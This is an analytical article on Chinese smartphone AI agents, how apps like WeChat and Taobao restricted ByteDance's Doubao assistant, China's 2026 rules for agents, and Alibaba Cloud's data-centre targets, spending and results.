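A phone agent also needs access to other companies' apps, and ByteDance found that an agent can easily lose it. On 1 December 2025, ByteDance released a preview of its Doubao phone assistant on ZTE's nubia M153 phone. The assistant could read the screen and tap buttons in other apps.

Within days, users reported that WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, was logging them out or blocking them from logging in. ByteDance then stopped the assistant from operating WeChat. Users reported similar obstacles in Alibaba's shopping app Taobao and in Alipay, the payment app of its affiliate Ant Group. ByteDance soon restricted the assistant in financial apps and some games, and stopped it from collecting the rewards that apps give to active users.

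Android normally prevents one app from reading another app's screen or operating it. An important exception is the **accessibility permission**, which lets software read the screen aloud for blind people or press buttons for people who can't. A user can grant it to an app in the phone's settings. A phone maker can also give its own assistant system permissions that ordinary apps can't get.

Controlling the operating system may not give Honor the advantage over ByteDance that 常 argues it does. ZTE gave Doubao deep access to the M153 phone, and the apps still blocked it. An app's owner can look for signs of automatic tapping, demand another login or suspend the account, and Honor can't prevent any of these by changing MagicOS.

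Alibaba is now on both sides of the dispute, because its own apps hinder a rival's agent while it sells an agent that needs access to rivals' apps. Alibaba can open Taobao and its map and travel services to Qwen Intelligence whenever it likes, but competing shops have less reason to open theirs. A user who asks for the cheapest headphones might get the cheapest pair on Taobao without learning that another shop charges less.

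### Security and traffic

App owners have a serious security argument. A bank's server may be unable to distinguish a helpful agent from malicious software that presses the same buttons. Criminals already trick people into giving them remote control of their phones, and banks look for unusual behaviour to catch them. If millions of customers start using agents, behaviour that now looks unusual will become common, and this fraud will be harder to spot. The bank may also have to deal with the complaint when an agent pays the wrong person.

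App owners also stand to lose money, because shopping and delivery apps earn a lot from advertisements and recommendations, which an agent skips. If an app earns 3 yuan in commission and 2 yuan from advertising on an average order, an agent that goes straight to the product costs it 40% of that income. The app's owner also risks becoming an interchangeable supplier, since the agent decides which shop to try first.

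Supporters of agents reply that people should be free to choose who uses their apps for them. A customer can already ask her son to order a coffee on her phone, and the café doesn't object.

The two motives lead to different behaviour. An owner worried about security might bar all agents from making payments but let them search, or admit any agent that passes an agreed test. An owner protecting traffic would admit its own company's agent and turn away a rival's agent with equally good safeguards. The security argument is strong for payments and private messages but much weaker for looking up the price of headphones.

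Jiao sees problems with requiring double authorisation, meaning consent from both the user and the app's owner. If the owner's consent is always necessary, a large platform can keep competitors out by refusing it. He suggests deciding case by case, through negotiation and industry standards.

### What has changed since

Phone agents have moved from a preview to retail sale. Nubia's NaviX Ultra, which includes the Doubao assistant, went on sale on 16 September, 第一财经 reports. Jiang Yuchen, who directs smart-product development for Oppo's ColorOS, said products like the Doubao phone had been good for the industry.

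WeChat now works with YOYO in a limited way. The two connect through **A2A** (agent-to-agent), in which one company's agent sends a request to another's instead of tapping through the other company's app. According to 松果财经, YOYO can find a contact, open the chat and start a call. The article doesn't mention reading messages or making payments. A2A suits Tencent because the company can decide what WeChat offers and see which agent is making a request.

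Honor says MagicOS 11 connects to more than 10,000 outside AI services. That count overstates how useful the agent is, because most people use a few dozen apps and one app's refusal can stop a whole task. If a task needs three apps and each has an 80% chance of admitting the agent, it can do the task only 51% of the time.

### Filings and licences

Chinese regulators approve the AI service and the phone separately. On 23 September, the internet regulator added YOYO Claw, Honor's AI service for phones, to its list of filed generative AI services, 智东西 reported. China introduced the filing system in 2023 for AI services that could influence public opinion. Companies must assess a service's security before filing it, and must file it before offering it. Filing doesn't measure how well an agent performs tasks such as booking flights. It is unclear whether YOYO Claw includes the large cloud model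 that Honor built with Alibaba.

Phones need a network access licence from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The NaviX Ultra received its licence on 1 September, after completing the process from model filing to network access, as 科技日报's *全球首款AI智能体手机获入网许可* (2026) reported. The whole Magic9 series followed on 29 September as part of the "first batch" of AI agent phones, according to 爱范儿's *荣耀 Magic9 全系列获“首批 AI 智能体手机”入网认证* (2026).

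A third scheme grades how advanced a device's AI is. In July, China awarded its first Level 3 certificates to 66 devices from 17 companies under a national standard introduced in May, according to Caixin's *China Issues First Level 3 Certifications Under AI Device Grading System* (2026). The grade is separate from the network licence, so a phone can be legal to sell whatever its grade.

### The November rules

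Rules written specifically for agents are newer. In 2025, some Chinese industry bodies adopted voluntary standards that limit how agents use the accessibility permission. National policy guidelines followed in 2026. In Sinocism's translation, they define agents as systems that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act autonomously.

On 6 November, the industry ministry published a notice on phones, tablets and wearables sold with agents already installed. Xinhua reports that it covers permissions, data security, users' rights and the way agents carry out tasks. 上海证券报 gives more detail:

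- **Compatibility:** developers have to test an agent with each device and operating system, and list the supported models in its settings.
- **Fraud:** a device has to pass a fraud-risk assessment before it gets a licence.
- **Identity:** each agent needs a unique code, so that investigators can trace what it did.
- **Updates:** companies have to submit a plan before they update an agent on phones already in use, including the timing, the number of users and the safeguards.
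- **Apps:** developers give permission for agents to use their apps with an electronic signature.

The two reports differ on the last point, which matters most to Alibaba. Xinhua says the ministry will encourage developers to declare whether they agree. 上海证券报 says the notice strictly forbids agents from operating an app without authorisation. Under the stricter reading, agents may not operate an app whose developer has never replied.

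Alibaba's agent operates apps by tapping the screen because most apps offer it no other means of access. If an app owner's silence counts as refusal, Alibaba or Honor would have to collect signatures from thousands of small developers, and a large rival could exclude the agent by not signing. If the ministry only encourages declarations, the agent could keep using apps whose owners haven't objected. Phone makers need to know which rule applies before they promise that an agent works "across apps".

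The fraud assessment deals with a weakness in the confirmation rule. Suppose a caller posing as a police officer persuades an elderly man to move his savings. The man asks his phone agent to make the transfer, and when it asks him to confirm, he says yes. The agent has followed the rule, but to protect him it would have to detect warning signs, such as a new recipient and a long call from an unknown number, and delay the payment.

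Advance review of updates could prevent a faulty agent from reaching millions of phones at once, but it could also delay repairs. If a coffee company redesigns its menu and the agent starts ordering the wrong drink, users would want a fix the same day. Alibaba could also change a model on its servers without sending anything to the phone, and neither report says whether this counts as an update.

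The Magic9 received its licence more than five weeks before the notice, so the licence doesn't show that the phone meets the new requirements. Honor may have to deal with them when it next updates YOYO.

The identity code could help settle the argument over security. If an app can verify the code, it can admit a tested agent and block unknown software. The agent would also need a cryptographic signature, because malicious software could copy a plain number.

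The code can show that YOYO bought a ticket for the wrong day, but the cause might be Alibaba's model, Honor's harness, a change in the airline's app or a user who approved the purchase without reading the date. 上海证券报 therefore goes too far in suggesting that the code will fully settle who is responsible when something goes wrong.

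## Data-centre capacity, spending and customers

In September, Wu said that Alibaba Cloud would operate more than 20 gigawatts (GW) of data centres by 2032. On 19 November he told investors that the target might come down because governments had changed their policies on computing power, according to 钛媒体's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*. He didn't give a new figure.

### What 20 gigawatts means

A gigawatt measures how much electricity a data centre can draw, and the amount of computing this supports depends on the chips. 钛媒体's *吴泳铭首先要给20GW“找工作”*, a commentary published two days after the keynote, cites estimates from Goldman Sachs and others that Alibaba Cloud has about 4 to 6 GW now. Reaching 20 GW in six years would require growth of 22% to 31% a year, or an average of about 2.5 GW of new capacity annually. That pace is fast but not unheard of. Amazon's AWS has already added more than 3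 GW in one year, and Microsoft reportedly plans to have 38 GW by 2032.

Data centres with 20 GW of capacity would use 175 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year at full load. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres worldwide used about 415 TWh in 2024, about a quarter of it in China. China used roughly 9,850 TWh in total that year, so Alibaba's maximum would equal 1.8% of national consumption, although some of its data centres will be abroad.

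Actual use should be lower than 175 TWh, because servers rarely all run at full load. At an average load of 60%, the total would be 105 TWh. The 175 TWh figure is the maximum only if the 20 GW includes cooling. If the 20 GW covers only the servers and cooling adds a fifth, the maximum is 210 TWh.

### Wu's argument about machine thinking

Wu justifies the target with a forecast of demand. He says machines now do less than 3% as much thinking as humans but could eventually do 1,000 times as much as humans. 澎湃新闻's *阿里CEO吴泳铭：计划训练5万亿至10万亿参数新模型，2032年阿里云数据中心规模将超20GW* (2026) also quotes a figure of 99.9% for machines' share of all thinking, which is equivalent (1,000 parts out of 1,001).

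Wu didn't define a unit of thinking. Tokens are the obvious choice, but the result depends on which tokens count. At Alibaba Cloud's July forum, a Chinese official said that the country processes 140 trillion tokens a day, 赵 reported. That is 100,000 per person. If a person thinks in words, at 200 tokens a minute for 16 waking hours, they think 192,000 tokens a day, and machines in China would already do 52% as much thinking as people. But most of the machines' tokens are probably text that models read. If models write only 5% of them, the figure falls to 2.6%, close to Wu's. Counting what people see and hear would make it much smaller.

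Machine thinking would have to grow about 33,000-fold to go from 3% of human thinking to 1,000 times as much, while Alibaba's 20 GW target is only about four times its present capacity. If Alibaba kept its share of the world's machine thinking, the remaining 8,000-fold increase would have to come from better chips and models, or from construction after 2032. Wu gave no date for reaching 1,000 times, so his argument would support a target of 10 GW or 100 GW equally well.

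Tokens would also have to get far cheaper. At 1,000 times human thinking, machines would write 192 million tokens per person per day. At Qwen4-Max's output price, that would cost $864, about 23 times the world's daily economic output per person. Cutting the cost to 1% of output would require prices to fall about 2,300-fold, which is conceivable. Mark Collier, who runs the PyTorch Foundation, told the July forum that in one case, better software for running DeepSeek's models cut the cost of tokens by 60% in six months. If costs kept falling at that rate, a 2,300-fold drop would take a little over four years. However, one software project is a weak basis for such a long extrapolation. Falling prices would also make Alibaba's revenue grow much more slowly than its token count.

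Wu compares today's coding tools to the electric light. When Edison opened his Pearl Street power station in New York in 1882, electricity mainly replaced oil lamps and candles, and products like washing machines and air conditioners came later. The comparison is a good reason to expect uses nobody has thought of yet, but a poor guide to timing. Those appliances took decades to become common, whereas AI chips are outdated within a few years, so chips bought in 2028 would earn nothing from big new products that arrived in 2045.

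His short-term argument is stronger. He says customers already want more computing than Alibaba can supply, and the latest results are consistent with that.

### The results to September

Alibaba now reports its cloud business together with T-Head, as AI Cloud and Compute Services. The June-quarter figures below come mainly from 阿里巴巴集團's *2026年六月底止季度业绩公告* (2026), the Chinese version of the company's stock-exchange filing. Alibaba published the September-quarter figures on 19 November. The margin for that quarter comes from 信報's *9988業績丨阿里巴巴第二季經調整盈利增92%*, and the other figures come from 饶's *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (2026).

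| Billions of yuan | June quarter 2026 | September quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud revenue | 48.4 | 61.0 |
| Growth on a year earlier | 45% | 53% |
| Adjusted cloud profit margin | 12% | 14.5% |
| Loss at AI labs and applications | 13.9 | 10.5 |
| Capital spending, whole group | 67.8 | 50.5 |
| Free cash flow, whole group | −44.7 | −34.5 |

Cloud revenue from outside customers grew 64% in the September quarter. The recurring part of that revenue, which excludes sales of computing equipment, grew 67%, according to Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth*, so one-off hardware deals don't explain the growth.

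AI products brought in 17.9 billion yuan, or 29% of the 61 billion yuan in cloud revenue. That total includes sales to Alibaba's own businesses, so AI's share of external revenue has probably risen from the 30% Alibaba Group reported for the March quarter.

The 14.5% margin overstates the profitability of Alibaba's AI business because it excludes the cost of developing Qwen, which is reported in a separate segment with the Qwen apps. That segment lost 10.5 billion yuan on revenue of 4.4 billion, while the cloud segment made an adjusted profit of 8.8 billion. Their combined loss was 1.7 billion yuan, down from about 8 billion in June.

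Alibaba's capital spending in the quarter ending 30 September 2026 was 50.48 billion yuan, 60% more than a year earlier. Some of the increase paid for higher component prices rather than extra capacity, according to 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026), which also mentions purchases of ordinary processors for agents. Alibaba's operations generated only 15.7 billion yuan in cash, which did not cover the spending and led to a cash outflow. 第一财经 reports that the outflow would have been larger without customers' advance payments for cloud services. Alibaba still has to provide the computing these customers have paid for.

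### Can Alibaba afford it?

Wu expects investment to peak in 2027 and the first half of 2028, and cash flow to turn positive in the second half of 2028. Alibaba had 474.5 billion yuan in cash and other liquid investments at the end of June, and raised HK$80 billion in August by selling new shares. If it used 40 billion yuan of cash a quarter until mid-2028, it would use about 320 billion in total, which it could afford. If capital spending rose by half and operating cash flow didn't, it would use about 550 billion and would probably have to borrow or sell more shares.

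Alibaba would probably need partners to pay for much of the full 20 GW. Its capital spending over the last two quarters works out at about US$35 billion a year. Six years at that rate comes to $210 billion, or $14 billion for each of 15 new gigawatts. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the cost of one gigawatt of AI data centres at $50 billion to $60 billion. Alibaba's own chips should be cheaper than Nvidia's, and part of the capacity will hold ordinary servers, but I doubt that this closes the whole gap. Wu said in September that Alibaba would invest with partners, and the target covers data centres that Alibaba Cloud operates, even if it doesn't own them.

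Alibaba has also kept its goal of earning more than $100 billion a year from external cloud customers by 2030, with a 20% margin. Its cloud revenue is now about $36 billion a year, including internal sales. If three-quarters of that is external, the goal requires growth of about 38% a year for four years. Wu forecasts growth of 30% to 45% for 2027. Four years of growth at those rates would bring external revenue to between $78 billion and $121 billion.

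### Selling tokens, capacity and results

On the Qwen AI platform, Alibaba bears the cost of idle chips when customers pay by the token, while customers who reserve capacity pay for it whether or not they use it. Subscriptions fall in between, since Alibaba gains when subscribers use less than they paid for. Agent hosting adds charges for sandboxes, storage and other services that an agent uses between calls to the model.

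Licences to phone makers are harder to price, because the maker sells each phone once but the phone's agent uses Alibaba's servers for years. Based on the estimated cost of the planner's output, an owner who gives the agent five tasks a day would cost Alibaba about $13 over three years, not counting input, screen operations and pictures. Either the phone maker pays as its customers use the agent, or the licence fee has to cover several years of use in advance. Alibaba and Honor haven't said which they chose.

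At the July forum, Feifei Li predicted that the market would soon move to agents that solve specific problems, with customers paying for the final result. Suppose Alibaba charged 1.50 yuan for each correctly checked invoice and spent 1 yuan on computing for each attempt. If 90% of attempts succeeded, it would spend an average of 1.11 yuan per correctly checked invoice and make a profit of 0.39 yuan. If only 60% succeeded, it would spend 1.67 yuan and lose 0.17 yuan.

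Customers would like this arrangement, because under token billing they pay for failed attempts too. It would also give Alibaba a strong reason to make its agents more reliable. But Alibaba and its customers would have to agree on what counts as a correct result, which is difficult if someone finds a mistake six months later. A supplier might also accept only the easy invoices.

Collier agreed with Li about what customers want, but pointed out that somebody still has to pay for the chips and data centres. The plans IT168 described in September all charge for use, capacity or a subscription, so this part of Alibaba's business has not yet made the change Li predicted.

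### What investors make of it

Citigroup estimated that 20 GW of capacity could support about $160 billion in external cloud revenue by fiscal 2033, or $8 billion per gigawatt (Ma, 2026, *Chinese cloud providers race to meet surging global AI demand*). If Alibaba Cloud has 5 GW now, it earns about $7 billion per gigawatt, so the estimate assumes that it can quadruple its capacity without earning less per gigawatt.

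Commenting on the target, 钛媒体 asks who will pay for the electricity and depreciation, which continue when chips are idle. At a 14.5% margin, a 14.5% drop in revenue would wipe out the cloud's profit if costs didn't fall. Alibaba also depends on other AI developers as customers. One of its managers said in July that at least half of China's large-model companies run on Alibaba Cloud. Many of them compete with Qwen, and some rely on investors' money to pay their bills.

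Wu says investments in AI computing pay for themselves within three years. To recover the 118 billion yuan spent in the last two quarters that quickly, Alibaba would need about 39 billion yuan a year in extra cash. The cloud business's entire adjusted profit is running at about 35 billion yuan a year, but that is after depreciation, so the business generates more cash than that. Recovering the money in three years is therefore possible but demanding.

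Sean (2026), in *Alibaba Cloud*, links the slower growth forecast for 2027 to the wait for Alibaba's own chips, so the forecast doesn't necessarily mean that demand is weakening. Yicai Global reports that Wu expects Chinese chips to become the main source of the cloud's revenue growth. A delay at T-Head would therefore now hurt the cloud business directly.

The Apsara announcements didn't produce a lasting rise in the share price. On 19 November, Alibaba's New York shares fell to $83.25, their lowest of the year. Shares in both New York and Hong Kong had lost about 43% since the start of the year, according to 凤凰网财经's *阿里三季度财报* (2026). Net profit had roughly tripled, but only because of investment gains. Adjusted profit was 19.9 billion yuan, a quarter below the market's forecast. On the morning of 20 November, the Hong Kong shares rose 2.4% while the Hang Seng Tech index fell 3.9%, perhaps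 because some investors had feared worse results.

### Customers abroad

On 23 September, Alibaba Cloud said it would open its first data-centre regions in Turkey, Finland and the Netherlands within 12 months, and expand in Malaysia, Germany, the United Arab Emirates and France. Chen Jing, a technology analyst quoted by Ma, says Chinese cloud providers used to serve mainly Chinese companies abroad and now compete for local ones. Local data centres shorten delays for these customers and help them meet rules on where data may be kept.

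Of the seven countries, the American chip rule of November covers only Malaysia, but China's own rules could affect them all. On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public, and the ministry says most AI technology will stay freely exportable.

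If the final list covers Qwen4-Max, whose weights are closed, Alibaba would need permission to install the model in Frankfurt. It could still serve German customers from China, but their data would leave Europe, which many companies can't accept. The distance would also slow agents down. If each call took an extra 0.2 seconds, a 30-call job would take six seconds longer. Alibaba could avoid the problem by running Qwen3.8-Max in Europe, since its text version is already public, but European customers would get the older model.

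Phones raise a similar question. If Honor sold phones in Europe with a closed Qwen model stored on them, each phone would carry a copy of the model out of China. The final wording will determine whether that counts as deployment overseas. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).
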